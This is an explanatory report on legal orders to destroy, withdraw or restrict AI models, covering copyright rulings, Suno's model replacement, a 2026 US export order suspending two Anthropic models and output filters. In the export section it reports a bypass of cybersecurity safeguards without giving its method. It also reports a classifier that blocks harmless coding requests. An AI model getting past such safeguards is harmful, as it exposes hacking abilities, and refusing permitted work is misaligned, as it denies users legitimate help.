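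### The American power to destroy a model

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. It also covers "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced, and its examples include printing plates and film negatives. A claimant can therefore argue either that a model's weights contain a copy, as GEMA did, or that the model is equipment for producing infringing copies, like a printing plate. The second argument could succeed even if the court accepted that the weights contain no copy. Under the statute the court "may" order destruction, so the judge still has to decide whether it is a fair remedy.

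The New York Times asked for this remedy when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, requesting the destruction of all GPT and other large language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its work. The request is far broader than GEMA's order, which concerns nine lyrics. It would cover a model trained on the articles even if the model could not recite any of them. It could also cover any safety classifier built on a language model.

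In April 2025 the judge allowed the main infringement claims to proceed, and the case is now part of a larger group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. So far it has affected the company's handling of data more than its models, through an order to preserve ChatGPT logs. In August 2026 PPC Land counted only two American decisions directly on point, both from other cases. The Times cannot obtain destruction under section 503(b) without a final judgment in its favour, although a court can impound materials while a case continues.

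In those two California decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges found that training language models on the claimants' books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) stresses that the Meta ruling depended on the evidence in that case. The Munich court distinguished both cases from Suno's because neither set of claimants had shown that the models produced substantial copies of their books. An American claimant who can show such outputs may therefore have a better chance of defeating a fair use defence and obtaining an order against the model.

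The first federal appeal ruling on AI training went against the developer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used Westlaw's editorial material to train a legal search tool. The tool found passages in existing court decisions and did not write new text. Internet Cases (2026) reported on October 1 that the appeal court, the Third Circuit, had rejected the fair use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in the pending AI cases almost immediately.

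The ruling does not decide whether a developer may train a model that generates new text on copyrighted works, and it does not bind the courts in California or New York that are hearing most of the large cases. It is also a poor guide to remedies, because Ross had closed years earlier and the judges had no reason to consider what would happen to users if a working product were withdrawn.

In India, the Delhi High Court ruled in 2026 on a claim by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call it the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright, and describe the outcome as a narrow escape for the company. The title's distinction between memory and retrieval matters for any remedy. With retrieval, a chatbot fetches an article when a user asks a question, so the article need not be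 in the model's weights. If copied text comes from retrieval, the developer can disconnect the source without changing the model or its trained refusals.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: destroying files but not models

The Bartz case led to an order to destroy files, but not models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The court held that Anthropic could train on books it had lawfully acquired and could scan printed books it had bought. It rejected the fair use defence for downloading the pirated books and keeping them in a general-purpose library. The remaining dispute was over how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books, which a remedy could address without affecting the models.

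Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 before fees for each of about 482,000 works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the company must destroy the original files from both libraries and any copies made from them, except where the law requires it to keep them.

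Anthropic also stated that no part of either dataset was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. This assurance matters as much as the deletion clause. If Anthropic had trained those models on the files, the authors could have argued that the weights were copies "originating from" the files, and the parties would have faced the question on which the Munich and London courts disagreed. The statement does not cover research models or internal tools.

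The settlement gives Anthropic limited protection against future orders. The authors gave up claims about the acquisition and copying of the listed works up to August 25, 2025, but kept their claims about outputs and about anything Anthropic does later. If Claude reproduced a long passage from one of the books, that book's author could still sue and ask for a remedy against the model.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reports that at least three notices of appeal followed in August 2026. Two came from law firms or groups of lawyers that wanted a share of the fees. The third came from an author who objected to the exclusion of books without registered copyright, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. These appeals may delay payments to authors, but none of the stated objections involves the destruction of the files or a request for an order against a model.

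### How a licence replaced Suno's models

Suno replaced all its models after settling with a record company, though no court had ordered it to. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, had sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Suno acknowledged in a court filing that its training data included tens of millions of recordings, but argued that this was fair use.

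Warner settled with Suno on November 25, 2025. The companies announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and that "the current models will be deprecated" when it did, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, and paying users would have a monthly download limit.

The announcement set no date within 2026 and tied the end of the old models to an event that Suno controlled. "Deprecated" is also a weak word for a legal commitment, because software companies often use it for a product they advise customers to stop using but still support for a while. A licence meant to end a model's use should specify when users lose access and whether the developer may keep the weights afterwards.

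In March 2026, 114 days after the announcement, Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, complained in *Where's V6?* (Ingham, 2026) that Suno's service still ran on the old, unlicensed v5 and that no replacement had appeared. He suspected that Suno had wanted to buy time and look better in court. He also thought that building a good model within the limits of a licence was harder than announcing one. Ingham was an open critic of Suno, and the second explanation would be enough to explain the delay.

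Suno launched v6 on September 9, 2026, and its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said it would retire all its previous models that day. The old models had run for 288 days after the settlement. Forty days before the launch, the Munich court issued its judgment against v3.5 and v4, noting that Suno had not deactivated them. But Suno had promised the replacement long before the judgment.

During those 288 days, Suno could develop the new models while the old ones served its users, so nobody had to go without the service or move to a competitor. A ninety-day deadline like the one in the FTC's Everalbum order would have expired in February, more than six months before v6 was ready. Meanwhile, companies that had licensed no recordings to Suno had to tolerate a product they considered unlawful, and Warner had to wait for the licensed model it had been promised.

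Suno retired every earlier model on the day it launched v6, which left it without a fallback. If v6 had developed a serious fault, the company would have had to keep running it, suspend the service or bring back a model it had promised to withdraw. A licence could avoid this by letting the developer keep one old model ready for a few weeks, for emergencies only.

### What went into v6, and how Udio differs

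Brody said that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch", on different data from earlier models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), the data included music from Suno's licensing partners, with Warner choosing which of its music to hand over, but nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno had also signed deals with the music companies BMG and Believe. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music to the model, so tests from launch day may not fully describe later versions.

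Suno also used data about its customers' preferences, which it collects by generating two versions of each song and recording signals about which one the user prefers. It says this data does not include audio that users uploaded. But the preferences available before the launch must have concerned songs from the older models, so v6 still learned something from those models indirectly. Under the FTC's Cambridge Analytica wording, a lawyer could argue that v6 was tainted as well. Warner evidently accepted the arrangement. A developer that wants a clean break should have its licence state whether it may reuse ratings, test results and other material that an old model helped to produce.

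The known safeguards around v6 mainly address copyright. Suno has committed to watermarking, which hides a signal in the audio so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and to fingerprinting, which compares audio with known recordings. It has also capped monthly downloads. These measures can help trace or limit copies, but they do not show whether the weights have memorised a song. Fingerprinting may also miss the problem in the GEMA case, where Suno generated new performances of existing melodies. Music Business Worldwide's account of the launch mentions no tests of memorisation, and when Suno calls v6 its best model yet, it is referring to musical quality.

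Suno still faces claims over its earlier models after retraining. Universal and Sony are still suing, and in August 2026 they added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admitted using a program to download audio from YouTube but disputed the companies' right to bring the claim. The music publisher Round Hill sued in August for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and the Canadian society SOCAN sued in September. Suno may need to keep its old weights as evidence in these cases even though nobody can use them to make music. A licence from a record company may not protect v6 against a new claim from GEMA, because the rights in a recording are separate from the rights in the song.

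Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner in November, and later signed licences with Kobalt and with Merlin, which represents independent labels. It agreed to a "walled garden", in which users cannot download the music they generate or distribute it outside the platform. Suno rejected that approach and still allows paying users to download music, within limits. Udio's restriction keeps outputs on the platform, which offers some protection even if a model has memorised a song. But it does not remove the song from the weights, and under the Munich court's reasoning an unlicensed copy there would still infringe copyright.

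## Carrying out a government order to cut off access at once

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off less than five hours later, whereas Suno ran its old models for 288 days after agreeing to retire them. The Commerce Department's order concerned who could use the models, not their training data. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could bring both models back on July 1.

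### The day of the order

Anthropic released the two products on Tuesday, June 9. Like their successors, they shared the same weights. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

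Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

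Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running when that deadline passed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately.

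The best record of the shutdown comes from a user, Willison (2026), whose *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 answered at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 Willison received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had taken 4 hours and 38 minutes to comply on the access route Willison was using.

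The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported the models or gave any foreign national access to them, but it did not order a shutdown for everyone. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own offices, unless the engineer was a lawful permanent resident, as well as a customer in Berlin. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Steptoe points out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the affected foreign nationals to keep the models available. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

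### Nineteen days of negotiation

By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that day asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined a meeting with the company at the Commerce Department, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

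On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Without it, even a vetted American company would have had to sort its staff by nationality. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were over 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to some version of Mythos earlier in June. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

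Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, though customers using it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. Some foreign Glasswing partners also waited, because Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

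### Can export law reach a model served over the internet?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

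Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

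The main legal dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

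Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also bases an argument on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

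The department could reply that foreign companies copy models by distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese laboratories doing this. But distillation resembles reconstructing source code, which the department does not treat as a release.

Rozenshtein (2026) offers the department a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore be an export in itself, wherever the weights were. To justify banning all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the letter named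 the models rather than any kind of answer, and never specified which controlled items the models might help build.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told *Fortune* that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, before a court could fully examine the theory. Four members of Congress from both parties had also asked, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public as the statute required. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

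The government could send such a letter again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that these letters do not need other departments' approval. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before a release. A developer may have good legal arguments against a letter, but it will probably have to comply while a court considers them.

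### Why the government acted and why Anthropic objected

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's own statements made this fear reasonable. The company had held back the first version of Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and it says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same weights, so if its safeguards failed, the public would have access to those abilities. Officials told Axios that no other company's models had reached that level, so they did not regard them as comparable threats.

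David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and that the government imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Sacks described the bypass as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". Another source familiar with the government's thinking said that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either paused access or started on a fix.

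The government had also begun to doubt Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. It had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite *Washington Post* reporting that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly removed a telecommunications firm when asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. This history helps explain why the order included Mythos 5, even though Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

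Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws in Amazon's report were minor. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in statute.

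The disagreement depends largely on how much an attacker could gain from Fable 5 that other models did not already offer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's tests. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

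These results weaken the case that the reported bypass was an emergency, but someone might still have found a worse one. Kessler told Congress that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but gave no results in the exchange that S&P Global reported. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied, though only Anthropic's summary of their view is public.

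### What the suspension did to safety

| Effect | Basis |
|---|---|
| The new classifier stops the reported bypass | Anthropic measured this: over 99% of attempts fail |
| Fable 5 blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic admits this for routine coding and debugging, without giving a rate |
| The bypass gave attackers nothing new | Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models on the flaws in Amazon's report |
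| Foreign intelligence services might have obtained the models' abilities | The Commerce Department asserted the risk; its letter did not say what uses it feared |
| American allies lost cyber defences | Axios asserted this without figures |
| Users were safer, or less safe, on other models | Neither the company nor the government gave figures |

The clearest gain is the new classifier, but the 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report and does not show how well Fable 5 resists others. The new classifier also raises more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It says the reported bypass stayed within this safety margin. If that is right, Anthropic made the model less useful to programmers to block a technique that posed little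 danger.

The agreement on testing may matter for longer. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to the tests. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and set up a team to monitor incoming reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale is based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. On June 12 the government and Anthropic had no such scale, so they could reach very different judgments about how serious the same report was.

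Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. The shutdown may have been politically necessary, if Sacks was right that the company had refused to act. It also removed any risk of misuse for nineteen days, which would have been valuable if attackers had already found a more serious bypass, though there is no public evidence that they had.

The suspension plausibly hurt defenders, but the harm is hard to estimate. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, so few partners can have come to depend on it. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and partners who still had the earlier version of Mythos may have lost little. However, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted". The number of serious flaws partners found each week before, during and after the suspension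 would help measure the harm, but neither Anthropic nor the government has provided those figures.

Anthropic's obvious substitute for the general public was Opus 4.8, which was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Opus 4.8 was less capable, but its protections against misuse were also weaker in Anthropic's own launch tests. Some users probably went to other companies instead. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, said that in a demonstration that week he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

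The order also affected a competitor. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. That gave the government more control over who could first use a capable model, but OpenAI had no published standard for when it could release the model more widely.

### The Pentagon's slower exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon had already decided to remove Claude from its systems over a period of months. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered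 Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The final deadline was therefore September 2.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, both filed on March 9 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. A district court in California heard the rest.

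In late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the administration's wider ban on Claude. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. As a result, according to MeriTalk, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could continue to work with Anthropic.

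On August 27 Lin struck down the designation under the other law, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because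 she did not think the law treated a contractor's openly stated restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, so the Pentagon may exclude Claude while the government-wide ban remains blocked. Anthropic may get another hearing. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that seventeen former national security officials asked the full court in October to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

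The Pentagon missed its own deadline. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven, a data-analysis system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the replacement had had "no operational impact" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The new models are from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

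Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe the change as a success. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he gave no measurements of accuracy. An anonymous official quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, was less positive, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home. That complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so it is weak evidence about the replacement models in Maven.

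Nobody has published a comparison of errors in intelligence analysis before and after the change. The exclusion also removed Anthropic's contractual ban on two uses, a safeguard that no test of a model would measure. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, a lesson that would apply whichever side was right in the dispute.

### The European Commission's power of recall

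Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power over general-purpose models. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

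This power has applied since August 2, 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties. The Commission does not appear to have publicly used the power to restrict or recall any model, so nobody knows how quickly it would act or how long it would give providers to comply. The Commission normally gives providers at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, but it can shorten this in urgent cases.

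A European order would probably be easier to carry out than the American one, because it would apply to the EU market and would not depend on each user's nationality. A developer could block access from EU countries and keep the model running elsewhere. It is not entirely clear what recalling a model would involve. The Act defines "recall" for AI systems, where it includes disabling their use, but not for the models inside them.

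### What a developer should be able to do within hours

An order that takes effect on delivery leaves a developer no time to work out a procedure, so the developer should rehearse these steps on a model that few people use and record how long the steps take.

1. Read the order for its exact scope. A lawyer and an engineer who are reachable at any hour should confirm that the order is genuine and write down which models, products, places and people it covers. They should also check whether staff may still handle the weights. They can send questions to the authority in writing, but should begin the shutdown without waiting for answers.

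2. Cut off the smallest group that satisfies the order. A developer that has verified its business customers may be able to keep serving some of them. If it cannot reliably separate the people the order covers from everyone else, it has to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

3. Close every route to the model, including apps, coding tools, direct connections from customers' software, other companies' clouds and internal tools. Agents need particular care because one may be halfway through changing a database. The developer should block new tasks first and bring running ones to a safe stopping point before the deadline.

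4. Offer a fallback model that the developer has already tested and has enough computing capacity to run. Engineers should confirm that its safeguards do not depend on the withdrawn model. The error message should name the fallback, as Anthropic's did, so that customers can decide whether it is suitable before they switch.

5. Keep a safety team that can lawfully work on the model. Rozenshtein warned that the American order might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A developer should know in advance which of its specialists such an order would exclude, and request permission for them on the first day.

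6. Preserve the weights, classifiers, settings and test results in restricted storage, unless the order requires their destruction. The developer should also pause the routine deletion of usage records where the law allows. With Anthropic's 30-day limit on those records, a suspension only eleven days longer than this one would have outlasted every record of how people had used Fable 5.

7. Check the shutdown from outside the company. Willison's script needed only a short greeting and a clock. A developer can run the same kind of test on every route and from several countries, and send the authority the time at which each one stopped answering.

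## Choosing a response and using output filters

The export order left Anthropic little choice but to withdraw its models. Most orders leave more options. The developer can filter the model's outputs, apply machine unlearning, retrain, withdraw the model, or seek a stay or a licence. An output filter is usually the fastest way to keep a model in service, but it satisfies only some orders. Before engineers start work, the developer should establish what the order concerns, how much data is in dispute, when it must comply, and how each option would affect safeguards it has already tested.

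### Working through the order

If an order only prohibits certain answers, a filter may be enough. If it requires the developer to remove what a model learned from some data, the developer has to change the weights. If it prohibits keeping certain files or the model itself, the developer must delete them. The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, for example, concerned possession of files. Andrews writes in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that the proposed terms gave Anthropic 30 days after final judgment to delete them.

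A filter can address only one of the two prohibitions in the Munich order against OpenAI, the one on answers. LG München I held that a copy exists even if reading it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, so hiding the lyrics from ordinary users does not remove the copy. A filter would not have ended the case before judgment either, because the court presumed that the infringement might recur and held that only a serious, unconditional undertaking backed by a penalty could rebut that presumption.

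An order that restricts possession of protected works can even interfere with an output filter. The law professor Edward Lee told Andrews that anti-plagiarism software needs copies of works to detect copying. A filter that compares answers with protected text needs them too, so a developer that must destroy every copy should ask whether it may keep an encoded list for filtering.

The amount of data matters mainly because it affects how thoroughly a developer can test. A developer can ask for the lyrics of nine songs in hundreds of ways and read the answers, but can only test a sample of a million articles. The developer must also be able to find the data. Eran Kahana, a lawyer who helped develop a framework for managing AI data, warned in the same article that a company that cannot extract the disputed information might have to destroy the whole model.

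The developer should then compare the deadline with the time each option needs, including testing. Testing comes last, so any delay in the earlier steps will leave less time for it. If the preferred option takes too long, a filter can reduce the harm in the meantime, though the developer should not present it as full compliance.

Finally, the developer should list which safeguards would still work and which test results would still be valid under each option. The developer must repeat the safety tests after either unlearning or retraining, and the time this takes can determine whether an option fits the deadline.

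Lawyers should seek a stay or a licence while the engineers work, because the company may get neither. Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction* reports that the Munich court refused OpenAI a grace period to make changes. OpenAI had complained that GEMA's licence terms were unreasonable, but the court found nothing abusive in GEMA's demand for an injunction. A developer under such an injunction is in a weak position to bargain over the price of a licence. Licences are also less useful in privacy cases, where a company may need consent from millions of people.

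### Matching text

An output filter is software that checks an answer before the user receives it. The simplest kind looks for word-for-word copies of protected works. The developer cuts each work into overlapping runs of, say, fifteen words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A program converts each run into a short number called a hash, which is always the same for the same words, and stores it in a table. As the model produces an answer, the program hashes the latest fifteen words and looks up the result in the table. The service has to hold back a few words during this check, or the user will have read most of the passage before the filter finds a match.

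This check is fast and takes little compute, and engineers can explain to a court exactly what it blocks. Its main setting is how many consecutive words must match before the filter blocks the output. A low threshold blocks phrases that many writers have used independently, while a high one misses real copying. Some of the passages in the GEMA case had only about fifteen words, so a fifty-word threshold would have missed them. Exact matching is also easy to defeat, because changing every fifteenth word leaves no fifteen-word run to match.

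Filters for near copies measure how much two passages overlap. One common measure divides the number of short runs that the passages share by the number of different runs in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose A is the set of thirteen three-word runs in a fifteen-word sentence. If the model changes one word in the middle, three runs change and ten survive, so J is 10/16, or about 0.63. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 would catch this copy. But changing every third word would leave no shared runs, and J would fall to zero, the same score as for an unrelated sentence.

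The Munich order also covers altered versions of the lyrics in the chatbot's answers, so a filter that catches only exact matches would not be enough. Missing a loose paraphrase matters less under copyright law, which often permits loose paraphrases, than under privacy law, because a sentence revealing that a named patient has depression does the same harm whether or not it repeats the words of the medical record.

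### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can catch some paraphrases because its developer trains it to judge what an answer conveys. But forbidden answers are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service produces ten million answers a day, and 100 of them disclose protected information. A classifier that catches 95% of those disclosures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other answers would block 95 disclosures and about 10,000 harmless answers, so about 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

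The developer could reduce the false alarms by running the classifier only on answers that mention a protected person or work, but the classifier would then miss answers that identify someone indirectly. The developer also needs to examine which harmless answers the filter blocks, because blocking first-aid advice could hurt someone, which is more serious than the nuisance of a blocked recipe.

### Steering an answer without changing the weights

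Some methods go further than blocking and try to produce an acceptable answer. The easiest is to tell the model not to discuss the disputed subject, but this is unreliable. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model, the verifier, which scores each draft and explains what is wrong with it. The first model tries again with this feedback until a draft reaches a chosen score, λ, or the permitted rounds run out.

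The researchers set the number of rounds by experiment. They run the process on *m* sample prompts, record how many rounds each one needs, and sort the results from lowest to highest. The limit is the number in position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the failure rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 samples and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th result. On average over new prompts of the same kind, the chance of reaching an acceptable score is then at least 1 − α, here 90%. If the verifier itself makes the wrong decision in a share ε of cases, the guarantee falls to 1 − α − ε, provided its errors do not depend on the answer. An error rate of 5% would bring it down to 85%.

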